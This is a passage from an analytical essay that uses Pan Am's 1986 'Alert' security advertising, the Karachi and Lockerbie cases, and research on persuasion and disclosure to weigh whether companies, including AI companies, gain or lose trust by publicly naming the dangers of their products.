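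These advertisements reassured people in an unusually concrete way, by promising that particular things would happen at the airport. Fireman writes that they raised eyebrows at other airlines, which avoided discussing safety and security in public. Dan Devlin of Trans World Airlines (TWA), Pan Am's main American rival across the Atlantic, denied that Pan Am was ahead but said that it wasn't something "you want to get into a public dispute about".

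By August, Pan Am's transatlantic flights were about two-thirds full, and a spokesman, Mike Clark, gave Alert part of the credit. Pan Am had mentioned terrorism prominently all summer while its planes filled up, which suggests that the mere mention of it didn't frighten customers off.

But these figures are weak evidence. August is a busier month than April, and the fear of terrorism may have faded by itself. The share of seats filled also depends on the number of seats. If an airline whose flights are 45% full cancels a third of them and carries the same number of people, the remaining flights will be 67% full. Fireman gives no figures for TWA, and knowing whether it recovered would help to show what the advertising did.

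### The hijacking at Karachi

On 5 September 1986 the *Wall Street Journal* printed a letter from Shugrue about Alert. He wrote that everyone who approached a Pan Am jet had to clear "exacting security screening", and that a checked bag stayed behind if the passenger missed the flight.

The same day, four armed men seized Pan Am Flight 73 during a stop in Karachi, Pakistan, on its way from Bombay to New York. They later opened fire on the passengers and killed about twenty.

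Clark told Fireman that Alert was in effect at every American airport Pan Am used but not at foreign airports such as Karachi, where governments were responsible for security. Yet Pan Am had advertised Alert to people who were afraid of terrorists abroad. Clark also said that the Karachi incident was the first of its kind since the programme began, which he called "one measure of its effectiveness". The government had been reassuring too. In an Associated Press report printed beside Fireman's article, a spokesman for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that its inspectors, who had visited about three weeks earlier, thought Karachi had "pretty high-level security".

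Sadanand Singh had been on board with his wife, Kala, and their two children. The gunmen killed Kala and wounded the others. Singh sued Pan Am in 1987, and he and his children said they had seen the Alert advertisements and relied on them in choosing the airline. As plaintiffs they had an interest in saying so, but their claim assumed that the campaign had worked, because they could have been defrauded only if the advertisements had reassured them.

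The Warsaw Convention, the treaty that governed international air travel, limited what an airline had to pay, in most of these cases to $75,000 a passenger, unless the airline's "wilful misconduct" had caused the harm. Wilful misconduct means acting, or failing to act, with the knowledge that injury will probably follow or with reckless disregard for whether it does. In the federal judge's first important ruling in the matter, *In Re Hijacking of Pan Am World Airways, Inc*, Sprizzo (1989) refused to decide before a trial that Pan Am had not committed wilful misconduct. One of his reasons was that a jury could conclude that Pan Am had advertised heightened security to get frightened people to fly.

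In April 1994, after a six-week trial, the jury found that Pan Am had engaged in wilful misconduct in connection with Alert, but that this misconduct had not caused the hijacking. It also found that flying into Karachi was not misconduct.

Pan Am asked Judge Sprizzo to set aside the finding about Alert. He refused in his 1996 ruling, *In re Hijacking of Pan American World Airways, Inc. Aircraft*. He said there was ample evidence that the airline had promised security measures it knew it could not or would not provide, or had no grounds for thinking it could provide. It had made the promises when worries about terrorism were cutting its revenue. It had done very little to improve security at any foreign airport and virtually nothing at Karachi, where it knew it had hardly any control.

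The Singhs still couldn't recover more than the limit. In *Shah v. Pan American World Services, Inc* (1998), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit accepted that a fraudulent claim about security can be wilful misconduct. But passengers must show that they would have escaped harm if the airline had done what it promised, and the jury had decided that the hijacking would have happened anyway. It made no difference that the Singhs might have taken another airline if they hadn't seen the advertisements.

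### The bags at Frankfurt

The Commission's report lets us compare one of Shugrue's promises with what Pan Am later did. He had said that the airline left behind any bag whose owner missed the flight. FAA rules were similar at high-risk airports such as Frankfurt and London's Heathrow, where an American airline could carry a bag only if its owner was on the plane or someone had opened and searched it.

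Bags transferred from other airlines made this rule expensive. If a connecting passenger didn't turn up and his suitcase was already in the hold, the aircraft had to wait while staff found and removed it. In early 1987 Pan Am began to X-ray all transferred bags, which did not show whether their owners were on board. In March 1988 Alan Berwick, the airline's head of security for Britain and Europe, asked headquarters whether the X-rays really removed the need to match bags with passengers. He wrote that he was well aware of the limitations of the machines and their operators.

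Headquarters replied that they had "fixed the problem". If a connecting passenger did not show up and his bag was in the hold, the plane would leave anyway ("we go!!!!!").

By April 1988, Pan Am was doing the opposite of what its vice-chairman had told *Wall Street Journal* readers. The airline said the FAA's head of security had agreed orally to X-rays as a substitute, but he denied this. Airport X-ray machines of the time could not reliably detect Semtex, the plastic explosive that investigators believe destroyed Flight 103 over Lockerbie on 21 December 1988. The bomb killed all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground.

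Records suggested that the flight might have carried one transferred bag that belonged to nobody on board. The Commission concluded that the bombing "may well have been preventable". It would not say that stricter procedures would certainly have stopped the bomb, because in 1990 investigators had not yet established exactly how it got onto the aircraft.

Pan Am had known about the weakness since the summer it launched Alert. K.P.I., a consulting firm it had hired to review its security, reported in September 1986 that somebody could slip an extra bag into the system at Frankfurt and get it onto a plane, and that only "good fortune" had so far prevented an act of terrorism. The consultants told the Commission that senior managers would not let them present this to the board. Pan Am's chief executive testified that management had seen the report as a bid for a lucrative contract, and that the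 airline had eventually carried out most of the recommendations within its control at Frankfurt.

Martin Huebner, who ran Pan Am's security in West Germany, thought that Alert had too few staff to guard the aircraft and that some of them were unqualified. In October 1988 he told headquarters that managers at Frankfurt kept the security staff to a minimum "for financial reasons".

The FAA had hardly been stricter. Its agents inspected Pan Am three times at Frankfurt and Heathrow between April and December 1988 and cited it for no violations. At the last inspection, in October, the inspector wrote that hard work and "the tenuous threads of luck" were holding the system at Frankfurt together, but concluded that it appeared to meet the minimum requirements.

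In May 1989, five months after the bombing, inspectors rated the other four American carriers at Frankfurt "good" and Pan Am "totally unsatisfactory". They found many of the same faults in August. In September the head of the FAA spoke privately with Pan Am's chief executive, and within a week the airline had corrected every violation. At the next regular inspection the FAA rated Frankfurt a model station. It seems the airline could have delivered much of what it had advertised three years earlier if its senior managers had insisted.

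A television drama about the bombing, by Britain's Granada and the American channel HBO, went further and portrayed Alert as a publicity stunt. In one scene, Pan Am launches the programme at New York's Kennedy airport with untrained dogs, which foul the terminal. In another, an executive explains that the $5 surcharge goes into the company's general funds. According to the Holmes Report, the producers admitted that some scenes were speculation but did not say which. Jeffrey Kriendler, Pan Am's head of communications, replied that the airline had spent far more on security than the surcharge brought in. That may be true, but Pan Am could have spent more than it collected and still provided much less security than it promised.

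### What the Lockerbie jury punished

The families of the Lockerbie victims also had to prove wilful misconduct to recover more than $75,000 each. In July 1992 a jury found that Pan Am and its security subsidiary, also called Alert, had committed wilful misconduct that was "a substantial factor in causing the disaster". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In re Air Disaster at Lockerbie Scotland on Dec. 21, 1988* lists the damages in the first three cases: $9,225,000 and $9,000,000 for the families of two lawyers at Pepsico, and $1,735,000 for the family of an electrician and part-time musician. Another 207 passenger cases were waiting on the result.

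Pan Am argued on appeal that the trial judge had wrongly excluded evidence relevant to whether its misconduct was *wilful*. The jury had not heard that the FAA had supposedly granted an oral waiver, that X-raying transferred bags satisfied British rules, or that some experts did not consider unaccompanied bags the greatest threat. In 1994 the appeals court upheld the verdict but sent the three awards back for recalculation.

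The trial centred on baggage. The families' lawyers argued that Pan Am had broken a security rule and so let a bomb through, and they could have made the same case against an airline that had never advertised its security. In the Karachi case, a jury did condemn the advertising, but that verdict added nothing to the damages. The courts therefore made Pan Am pay for how it handled baggage, and its boasts about security made little difference to its liability.

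Speaking publicly in 1986 may still have hurt Pan Am's reputation. The bombing made Alert look like a confidence trick, and the television drama might never have been made if the airline had kept quiet. Pan Am entered bankruptcy in January 1991, and Najeeb Halaby, who had once run it, called Lockerbie the "fatal blow".

Nobody can tell from a single case how much of the damage came from the broken promise and how much from the bomb. Savage cites a study of American crashes between 1960 and 1985, which found that the airline involved lost only about 10 to 15% of one month's business. If Lockerbie did far more harm than that, the hypocrisy could be part of the reason. But so could the scale of the attack, the fear that terrorists would choose Pan Am again, or the airline's poor finances, which had already kept its security staff small.

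### "Never say safe", or "never promise what you don't provide"?

Gioino draws the lesson that an airline should not talk about its safety. A narrower lesson would be that it should not promise safety measures that it doesn't carry out. Pan Am talked about its safety and promised measures it didn't carry out, so its downfall fits either lesson.

I would expect a test of the broader rule to involve an airline that advertises its security, does everything it advertised, and is attacked anyway. If the public turned on that airline as it turned on Pan Am, the advertising itself would be to blame.

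None of the airlines that talked openly about danger fits that description. The publicists of 1989 worried about this case, but they were making a prediction and had no example.

The complaints after Lockerbie fit the narrower rule better. Aphrodite Tsaris, whose daughter died on Flight 103, told the Holmes Report that Pan Am could have improved its reputation "if they had been more honest". Patrick Jackson, a public relations adviser, told the same magazine that a company that cannot keep a promise should publicly explain why. Both wanted Pan Am to say more about its security, including what was not working.

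### A warning about a named airline

The public warning about Pan Am flights before Lockerbie came from an American embassy, not from the airline. On 5 December 1988, about two weeks before the bombing, an anonymous caller told the American embassy in Helsinki that within two weeks a Finnish woman would carry a bomb onto a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States. The FAA passed this on to airlines in a bulletin. On 14 December the American embassy in Moscow posted the warning publicly, and it reached much of the city's American community of about 2,000, who usually flew home on Pan Am through Frankfurt.

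The Commission looked for passengers who had changed their plans because of the notice and found one. That passenger was booked through Frankfurt for 16 December and switched to a direct flight two days later.

The notice gave the airline, the airport and the fortnight, and it is hard to imagine a more alarming statement about an airline. If it put off only one traveller, a general remark about the risks of flying would presumably put off very few. The comparison has limits, because the notice went up shortly before Christmas, when people had firm plans, and the Commission could have missed somebody who rebooked. Finnish police soon judged the call unreliable, and later investigations found no link between it and the bombing.

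The notice instead caused trouble because officials had told Americans in Moscow about the threat but not the general public. The Commission thought this looked like a double standard. It recommended that the government disclose threats in some circumstances and, when it does, generally tell everyone.

### Did Lockerbie retire the word "safe"?

Gioino attributes the claim that airlines stopped using the word "safe" for good because of Lockerbie to Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, but she doesn't say where he made it. *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads* (Linshi, 2015), a Time article, is probably her source. It quotes Winn on Pan Am and, like her article, goes on to discuss safety briefings made as musicals and short films.

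Winn's own words there are milder. He said that Pan Am had advertised itself as the safest and most secure airline, and that "airlines since then have been really careful how they say what they say". He did not say that they had stopped mentioning safety. Linshi paraphrased him as saying that airlines decided to "quit bragging about safety". Eleven years later, Gioino's version was that they had given up a word for ever.

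Linshi also writes that airlines often advertised safety from the 1920s until the late 1980s, which would make Lockerbie a sharp turning point. But Fireman reported in 1986 that Pan Am's rivals were already avoiding the subject when Alert appeared.

Some airlines also began talking publicly about safety within ten years of the bombing. After a string of bad crashes in the 1990s, USAir ran advertisements about its new safety measures. The advertisements offered reassurance, but they also implied that the airline's safety had needed improvement. The television comedy show *Saturday Night Live* parodied them with the jingle "USAir: We learn something from every crash."

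After the ValuJet crash of 1996, people began to associate Kiwi International, a small discount carrier, with ValuJet. Kiwi responded by advertising its "perfect safety record". Most small new airlines could have made the same claim, so it was weak evidence that Kiwi was safe. A few years later the FAA shut Kiwi down for safety violations.

Fly the Branded Skies describes both campaigns but gives no passenger figures for either, so the campaigns can't show whether the advertising won or lost customers. They do show that "for good" is wrong. The parody is also weak evidence of harm, because comedians could have joked about the crashes even if USAir hadn't advertised. As with Pan Am, Kiwi's own conduct discredited its boast.

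After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the whole industry returned to the subject. *Air Security and Terrorist Threats* describes how passenger traffic plummeted and how airlines and the government then told the public that the skies were safe again. They pointed to better security, closer federal supervision and a law that Congress passed in November. No airline had to claim that it was safer than its competitors. By December, international airports were busy again for the holidays, although passenger numbers were still down.

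Reassurance did not prevent a partial recovery, but it is impossible to say how much it helped. People could also see real changes, three months had passed, and many wanted to visit their families. On 22 December, Richard Reid tried to set off a bomb in his shoe on an American Airlines flight from Paris to Miami, which made the assurances look premature.

The airlines had a poor record on one of those changes. Through the 1990s they had resisted a general rule requiring them to match each bag with a passenger, the precaution Shugrue had boasted of in 1986, because they thought the delays would drive customers away.

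In 2020 the danger was infection, and airlines talked about it constantly, advertising their cleaning, masks and cabin filters. Closed borders and lockdowns determined how many people flew that year, so the collapse in traffic is almost no evidence of whether the advertisements reassured passengers or alarmed them.

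## Does naming a danger make people more afraid, or more trusting?

Gioino takes her explanation of the airlines' silence from George Lakoff, a linguist who has advised American progressives on political language. Lakoff called his 2004 book *Don't Think of an Elephant* because nobody can understand that instruction without thinking of an elephant.

His argument concerns *frames*, the mental structures through which people make sense of a subject. A single phrase can call up a whole frame. "Tax relief", one of his examples, casts tax as an affliction and whoever cuts it as a rescuer, so a politician who says he opposes tax relief has already accepted his opponents' picture. Denying a frame evokes it too. Lakoff's best-known case is Richard Nixon, who said on television during the Watergate scandal that he was not a crook, and so made people think of him as one. (By then they had other reasons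 to.)

Lakoff did tell Democrats to speak, but to use their own words instead of repeating their opponents'. An airline that took this advice would talk about its experienced pilots, as American did in the 1980s. But a company that issues a warning wants people to think about the danger, so if Lakoff is right, repeating the warning should make it more effective.

Gioino's argument also depends on more than the elephant example. Naming a danger has to bring it to mind, thinking about it has to make people more afraid, and that fear has to make them trust the company less or avoid its product. But people can think about a plane crash without becoming much more afraid of one, and they can be afraid and still trust a company that was honest with them.

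Effects also shrink along a chain like this. Suppose that naming the danger shifts people's thoughts by 0.8 of a standard deviation, a large effect, that each standard deviation of extra thinking raises fear by 0.2, and that each standard deviation of extra fear lowers purchases by 0.3. If naming the danger affects purchases in no other way, they fall by 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.05 of a standard deviation, which an airline would struggle to notice. The numbers are invented, but they show why a near-certain first step gives Gioino's argument little support.

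### White bears

The psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues ran a version of the elephant exercise in 1987, using a white bear. They asked people to say their thoughts aloud for five minutes without thinking of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they failed, which they did repeatedly. When the experimenters then asked them to think of the bear, they thought of it more often than people who had been allowed to from the start.

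Wegner later explained such results with two mental processes. One searches for something else to think about, which takes effort. The other checks automatically whether the forbidden thought has come back. If the mind is busy, the search falters but the checking continues, so the thought comes back. The search can also create reminders. Somebody who stares at a computer to avoid thinking of the bear may later find that the computer reminds him of it.

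Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, tested this theory with a meta-analysis, pooling the results of 31 suitable experiments. The figures below are differences between two groups, measured in standard deviations. A positive figure means that people trying to suppress a thought had it more than people trying to concentrate on it.

| When the experimenters measured the thought | Mind otherwise free | Mind busy during suppression |
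|---|---|---|
| During suppression | −1.38 | +0.34 |
| Afterwards | +0.19 | +0.08 (three comparisons only) |

People can suppress a thought well while they are trying to, as long as they have nothing else to do. Suppression backfires when they have another task, such as memorising a string of numbers or putting up with pain. The effect is modest even then, since a difference of 0.34 means that if we randomly pick one person who is suppressing a thought and one who is concentrating on it, the suppressor will have the thought more often in about 60% of pairs.

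The famous later rebound is weaker still. Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001), in *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found it small to moderate, depending on the thought and on how the experimenters measured the rebound. In the newer meta-analysis the overall effect size is 0.19, which is not distinguishable from zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to be published only when they find an effect. Wang and colleagues warn that this correction is imprecise when studies differ as much as these do.

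Gioino needs a comparison between passengers who read the word "safe" and passengers who read nothing of the kind, and none of these numbers quite measures that. The comparison group was concentrating on the thought, and the meta-analysis left out studies that let the comparison group think about whatever they liked. It's easy to believe without an experiment that passengers who read "safe" will think of danger more often. But advertisements don't usually tell anyone to suppress a thought, so Wegner's theory applies mainly to nervous flyers who already have the thought of crashing and are trying to suppress it before the airline says anything, perhaps while distracted by bags and boarding passes.

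The theory can also work in an advertiser's favour. Wang and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Houston and Wegner in which people who tried to resist advertisements ended up believing in the product *more* than people who tried to believe in it. If that held generally, reassurance would work well on a suspicious public. One old experiment is weak support for that conclusion, but Gioino can't use this research to support the elephant example and ignore this result.

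A listener who hears a denial might forget the "not" and remember the rest. *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"* (Mayo, Schul and Burnstein, 2004) found that people handle a denial well if the denied word has a ready opposite. They turn "not untidy" into "tidy" and remember it that way. Nixon's "I am not a crook" was risky because a denial without an obvious opposite tends to leave the denied idea in memory. "Dangerous" has an everyday opposite, so an airline can say "safe" instead of "not dangerous".

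### From the thought to the fear

There is less evidence that reminding people of a danger frightens them much. Wang, Cole and Chancellor (2016), in *Media's Impact on People's Anxiety Levels toward Air Travel*, showed 149 college students a television programme about the TWA airliner that exploded in 1996, and showed another 111 a reel of airline commercials. The students rated 16 worries about flying from 1 to 7 before and after watching. For the second rating, the researchers asked them to imagine they were about to board.

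Among the students who saw the programme about the explosion, fear of flying in general rose from 2.07 to 2.47 and fear of a crash from 3.18 to 3.47, but neither change was statistically significant. Only two of the 16 worries changed significantly. Fear of losing control rose by half a point, and worry about lost luggage, which had been the biggest worry, fell, perhaps because luggage seems unimportant after an explosion. In the group that saw commercials, 13 worries eased slightly, but only the worry about missing a connection eased significantly. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of the 32 comparisons would be expected to be significant by chance, and three were.

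General fear rose by 0.40 among people who watched the programme and fell by 0.26 among those who watched the commercials, a gap of two-thirds of a point, so the programme probably did frighten people somewhat more. But footage of a destroyed airliner is a far stronger reminder of danger than a line about safety in a magazine. The commercials were relaxed and humorous, so the experiment is also weak evidence of how people react to explicit reassurance. Wang, Cole and Chancellor suggest that people who are unfamiliar with flying might be less anxious if they had more information about aircraft safety.

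The students were young and not very frightened to begin with. The study cites an estimate that 13.2% of the general population has some degree of flying phobia, and these people might react more strongly. An airline has a reason to be careful with them even if the average reader isn't bothered.

Fear can keep people from flying. Wang, Cole and Chancellor cite figures showing that American flights of under 250 miles were down by 26.2% in June 2003 from two years earlier, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of that drop came from security checks, which make a short flight hardly worth the trouble. People were also reacting to the murder of thousands, a far greater shock than any company's statement. The Moscow embassy's 1988 notice about Pan Am was only a warning, though a very alarming one, and investigators found one passenger who changed his plans because of it.

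### Confessing first

Whether naming a danger reduces trust in the speaker is a separate question, and the experiments on it mostly contradict Gioino. *Stealing thunder* means disclosing bad news about yourself before someone else does. Lawyers do it when they tell the jury about their own client's criminal record before the prosecutor can.

*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments with 1,573 people. In the main one, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about an invented anti-corruption politician whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. In every version, he had returned the money. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 when an oversight committee revealed the donation and 4.75 when he revealed it himself. The rating rose to 5.63 if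 he also explained why he was coming forward, and to 5.73 if he explained how his team had discovered the problem.

Across all six experiments, confessing first correlated with trustworthiness at 0.13, credibility at 0.09 and perceived expertise at 0.08. A correlation of 0.13 is roughly equivalent to about 56 or 57 people out of 100 trusting a speaker who confesses first, compared with 43 or 44 trusting one who doesn't. That benefit is useful but too small to repair a bad reputation. Some experiments, taken alone, did not find every benefit of the added explanations, and the team rightly pooled these weaker results with the rest.

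People who report their own faults seem less biased because they are speaking against their own interest. Another explanation is that people treat secret information as more important than freely available information, so a company makes its bad news seem less interesting by volunteering it.

In every version of these experiments, though, the public learns of the scandal, either from the politician or from a committee. No version tests what happens when he keeps quiet and gets away with it. The results can therefore guide a company that expects exposure, but not one deciding whether to mention a danger that nobody else would have brought up. The experiments also concern faults already committed, so they are evidence about admissions and apply only loosely to warnings.

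Experiments on companies give more mixed results. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that disclosing bad news first considerably reduced its impact for companies with poor reputations, because people found them more trustworthy for it, but made no difference for companies with good reputations. This suggests that companies with poor reputations have the most to gain from candour, which would include AI companies if Amodei is right that the public distrusts the whole technology industry.

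*An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure* found that disclosing a problem first helped a brand keep customers' trust when the problem was moral misconduct, but not when its product had harmed people. Most earlier experiments had used harmful products and still found a benefit, so the results conflict. A fatal crash is a case of product harm, where the evidence for candour is least settled.

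Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that stealing thunder worked better when people weren't aware that the company was trying to persuade them and when they were already attached to the brand. Hearing about the crisis from the company itself did not change how serious people thought it was, which is relevant to fear as well as trust.

The finding about persuasion is a problem for anyone who sells a product while warning about it. Admitting a danger earns trust because it seems to go against the speaker's interests, so the speaker should lose that advantage if listeners decide the admission is self-serving. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can also advertise how powerful the technology is. Sacks's theory of regulatory capture gives people another selfish motive to suspect.

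Related research suggests how much this suspicion could matter. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, which covers 61 papers, found that telling people somebody had paid for an article or post lowered its credibility and their opinion of the brand, and made them more alert to persuasion and more resistant to it. Whether honesty earns trust therefore depends on what people learn from it. These readers learned of a commercial motive they might otherwise have missed.

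Disclosing a problem can also increase trust without protecting sales. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues mention the tennis player Maria Sharapova, who announced her own failed drug test in 2016. She won wide support for her honesty but still lost several big sponsors.

### An advertisement that mentions a drawback

Research on *two-sided messages*, which give a product's drawbacks as well as its merits, comes closer to Gioino's comparison. Experiments that compare these with one-sided messages, which leave out the drawbacks, measure the effect of mentioning them.

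O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 107 such comparisons, involving 20,111 people. The average correlation between giving both sides and persuading people was −0.002. If admitting a problem with yourself were generally less persuasive than saying nothing, the correlation should be clearly negative.

The average effect is zero, but individual results vary. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a *prediction interval*, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall. For two-sided messages it runs from −0.28 to +0.27, so mentioning a drawback will noticeably hurt some campaigns and noticeably help others. The same is true of almost every technique they examined, from humour to vivid language, with 28 of the 30 intervals including both harm and benefit. These results don't give executives a general rule, whether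 "never mention the danger" or "always be open about it".

Some of the variation depends on whether the message answers the objection it raises. Outside advertising, messages that raise an objection and refute it tend to persuade better than one-sided ones, while messages that leave it unanswered do slightly worse than one-sided ones. Researchers have run few experiments with refutation in consumer advertising, so it is unclear how far the pattern holds there.

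This fits at least one of the airline stories. Watson's 1938 newspaper feature brought up readers' fear of reckless pilots, then countered it by describing the pilots' golf, flower gardens and medical check-ups. Pacific's advertisement about sweaty palms brought up a fear without countering it.

Amodei claimed that honesty about risks is no worse for trust than ignoring them. An average effect of zero is about what he would predict, though persuading people isn't the same as earning their trust. More importantly, most products have milder drawbacks than death. Admitting that a car has a small boot doesn't frighten people, and the results might be different if every message in these studies had mentioned a fatal risk.

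### How buyers read silence

In economic theory, silence can hurt a seller more than anything it could say, though Gioino treats silence as safe. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure traces this argument partly to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981.

Suppose five airlines have safety scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Passengers know the five scores but not which airline has which. If every airline is silent, passengers assume that each has the average score, 50. The safest airline can then raise passengers' estimate of its safety by 40 points by publishing its score. Once it does, passengers know that no other airline has a 90, so they lower their estimate of the airlines that are still silent.

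| Scores of the silent airlines | What passengers assume about each | What the safest of them gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 40 |
| 10, 30, 50, 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 10, 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The best airline discloses its score first, then the next best, until only the worst stays silent and passengers correctly infer that it is the worst. The airline in the fourth row has a bad score of 30, but it gains by admitting it because passengers had assumed something worse. Similarly, if the public already thinks very badly of an industry, a company may improve its standing by publishing bad news that is better than people expected.

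Real airlines stayed silent for decades, so some part of the argument must fail for them. The argument assumes that an airline can prove its score and that publishing it does the airline no harm, and either assumption could be wrong. If publishing a score frightens customers or provokes rivals, the safest airline could lose more than the 40 points it would gain. It would then keep quiet, and the unravelling would never start. If the real scores are bunched at 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, the safest airline gains only 2 points, so even a small loss is enough to stop it. Savage found that statisticians can't tell mainstream American airlines apart by their safety records, so the bunched scores are the realistic ones.

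Passengers then have no reason to think worse of any particular airline, since all of them are silent and airlines customarily don't talk about such things. This custom protects the airlines as long as none of them breaks it. Once American seemed to advertise a safer route in the 1930s, passengers would have begun to take United's silence as a sign that its route was less safe. This may be why United's president felt he had to reply.

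Passengers could still decide that all airlines are unsafe and take the train. But they hear about crashes from newspapers and the government, so they have little need to infer danger from the airlines' silence.

The theory also assumes that people are good at noticing what a seller leaves out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player has private information and can reveal it to another or withhold it. The informed players disclosed good news but withheld bad news, whereas the theory predicts that every seller except the worst will disclose. They correctly expected that many of the other players would not be suspicious enough of silence, and they benefited from withholding bad news as a result.

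That result favours Gioino. If people don't hold silence against a company, Amodei can't assume that they would punish him for it. But Jin and colleagues found that players weren't suspicious enough of silence when they didn't get repeated feedback. People who keep finding out what a silent seller was hiding can learn from it. On Amodei's account, ordinary people have had decades of such lessons from companies and governments. We can't tell from this game whether those lessons make people better at interpreting silence or only make them distrust whatever anyone says.

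The theory also doesn't distinguish between a company that has never talked about the dangers of its product and one that has just stopped and has no custom to explain its silence.

### Calming people down and waking them up

Peter Sandman, an American consultant on risk communication, separates a risk's *hazard*, the harm it is likely to do, from its *outrage*, how upset it is likely to make people. PR News' *Risk Communication Formula* quotes him putting the correlation between the two at about 0.2, which would mean that differences in hazard account for only about 4% of the differences in outrage. His figure is a rough estimate, but plane crashes and car crashes illustrate the weak correlation.

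Sandman says the communicator's task depends on how high the hazard is and how upset people are. When the hazard is low and people are very upset, the task is *outrage management*, which he sums up as "Calm down". When the hazard is high and people are not upset enough, it is *precaution advocacy*, or "Watch out!" When the hazard is high and people are rightly upset, the task is to help them cope. He calls this *crisis communication* in an article published by AIHA (2018), an American association for workplace health specialists.

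By the 1980s airlines had a clear case for using outrage management, Sandman's way of calming people, because flying had become much safer while most Americans thought it had become more dangerous. But Sandman's *Four Kinds of Risk Communication* recommends something very different from the norm of silence: listening, acknowledging, apologising and sharing control, preferably in person, with the audience doing most of the talking. British Airways' openness with passengers on board was closer to this approach.

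Sandman's advice suits a meeting between a factory and its neighbours better than an advertisement that millions of people will glance at. Everybody at the meeting has come because they are already upset, so acknowledging that doesn't give them a new worry. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between Sandman and the airlines. An airline that discusses danger openly with worried passengers but not in magazine advertisements isn't necessarily contradicting itself.

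Precaution advocacy has the opposite aim. In *Precaution Advocacy*, Sandman recalls that he started out helping environmental groups arouse public concern about factory emissions and the need for recycling. The idea was to create some "healthy outrage" and use it to get people to act. Greater public worry was a sign of success for these campaigners, as it is for anyone who issues a warning.

In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, messages with a stronger threat were slightly more persuasive than messages with a weaker one. The average correlation was 0.10 over 48 comparisons, although the prediction interval was very wide, from −0.40 to +0.55. "Persuasive" here means that people moved towards what the message recommended, such as a safer habit, not that they liked whoever was warning them.

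An environmental group also warns about somebody else's factory, so if its campaign succeeds, people are outraged at the owner. A company that warns about its own industry is both the campaigner and the owner, a case that Sandman's scheme doesn't readily cover. Such a company might do precaution advocacy perfectly and still find that the people it alerted are outraged mainly at the company. Gioino could make her case more strongly with this point than with the elephant.

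Sandman's distinction doesn't measure how large a hazard is, either. Two people can agree on all the psychology and still disagree about what a company should say, because one thinks the danger is small and sees a warning as needless alarm, while the other thinks it is large and sees reassurance as negligence.

### When does speaking first pay?

The findings on fear and on trust can both be true, because they hold in different circumstances. A rough calculation helps to separate these. Let *L* be the reputation a company loses if somebody else reveals a danger, *t* the part of that loss it avoids by speaking first, and *p* the chance that somebody else will reveal the danger if the company doesn't. Speaking costs the company *L* − *t* for certain. Silence costs it *pL* on average. If the company cares only about its reputation, it should speak when

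*p* > 1 − *t*/*L*.

If speaking first prevents half the damage, a company is better off doing it when exposure is more than 50% likely. If it prevents only a fifth, exposure has to be more than 80% likely. The stealing-thunder experiments compare versions of a scandal that has already come out, so they don't measure the fraction of the damage that speaking first prevents (*t*/*L*). But their effects on trust are small, which suggests that a purely self-interested company with a well-kept secret would usually do better to keep it.

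By contrast, a company reveals nothing new and can't lose much by mentioning a danger that everybody already knows about. American airlines were in this position in 1929 and 1989. The passenger who was thinking about the beach is different. He knows in principle that planes crash, but he isn't thinking about it, and an advertisement can remind him.

A company therefore has to consider who is listening as well as what they know. A statement that does no harm with worried people can unsettle calm people who overhear it. If only a small minority are worried, it makes sense to deal with them separately, as the airline does. But if most people are already worried, mentioning the danger can unsettle only a few, and a company that avoids the subject gives up whatever trust it could have won from the worried majority.

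The chance of exposure depends on journalists, regulators, competitors and the company's own staff. Pan Am, whose internal memos described its weaknesses at Frankfurt, had far more to fear from disclosure than an airline hiding only the general risk of flying. However, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite research in which people who confessed were more credible when they would probably have escaped detection. So a confession gains the most credibility when a selfish adviser would recommend silence, and *t* rises as *p* falls. Spontaneous honesty may benefit a company somewhat more than the inequality suggests.

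Offering a remedy also helps, at least when the speaker wants people to act. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that messages were more persuasive when they depicted the recommended action as effective (average correlation 0.198) or as something the audience could do (0.199). Both correlations are about twice the one for making the threat stronger. They come from separate studies, so they don't prove that adding a remedy makes a frightening message more persuasive, but a speaker with room for one more paragraph should probably use it to describe the solution.

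Repairing the damage may do less for trust than being candid about it. Across the six experiments by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, whether the speaker had acted to repair the damage made no detectable difference to how trustworthy readers found him. They seem to have judged him by his candour. But these readers were students reading about a stranger, with no money or health at stake. A customer whom the product could injure might care more about the repair.

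The remedy also depends on the danger. A nervous flyer can take the train, and a smoker can stop smoking. If no listener can avoid a danger alone, the speaker has to offer a collective remedy, such as a law, and people must believe both that the law would work and that their support could help pass it. Convincing people of both in a thirty-second commercial is harder than convincing them that smoking is bad for them.

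## How does an AI company differ from an airline?

Airline passengers can look up their odds of dying in a crash. In 2025 airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers on 38 million flights, and 387 people died in accidents, according to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. That comes to 78 deaths per billion passengers. At that rate, someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 35,000 years, on average, before dying in a crash.

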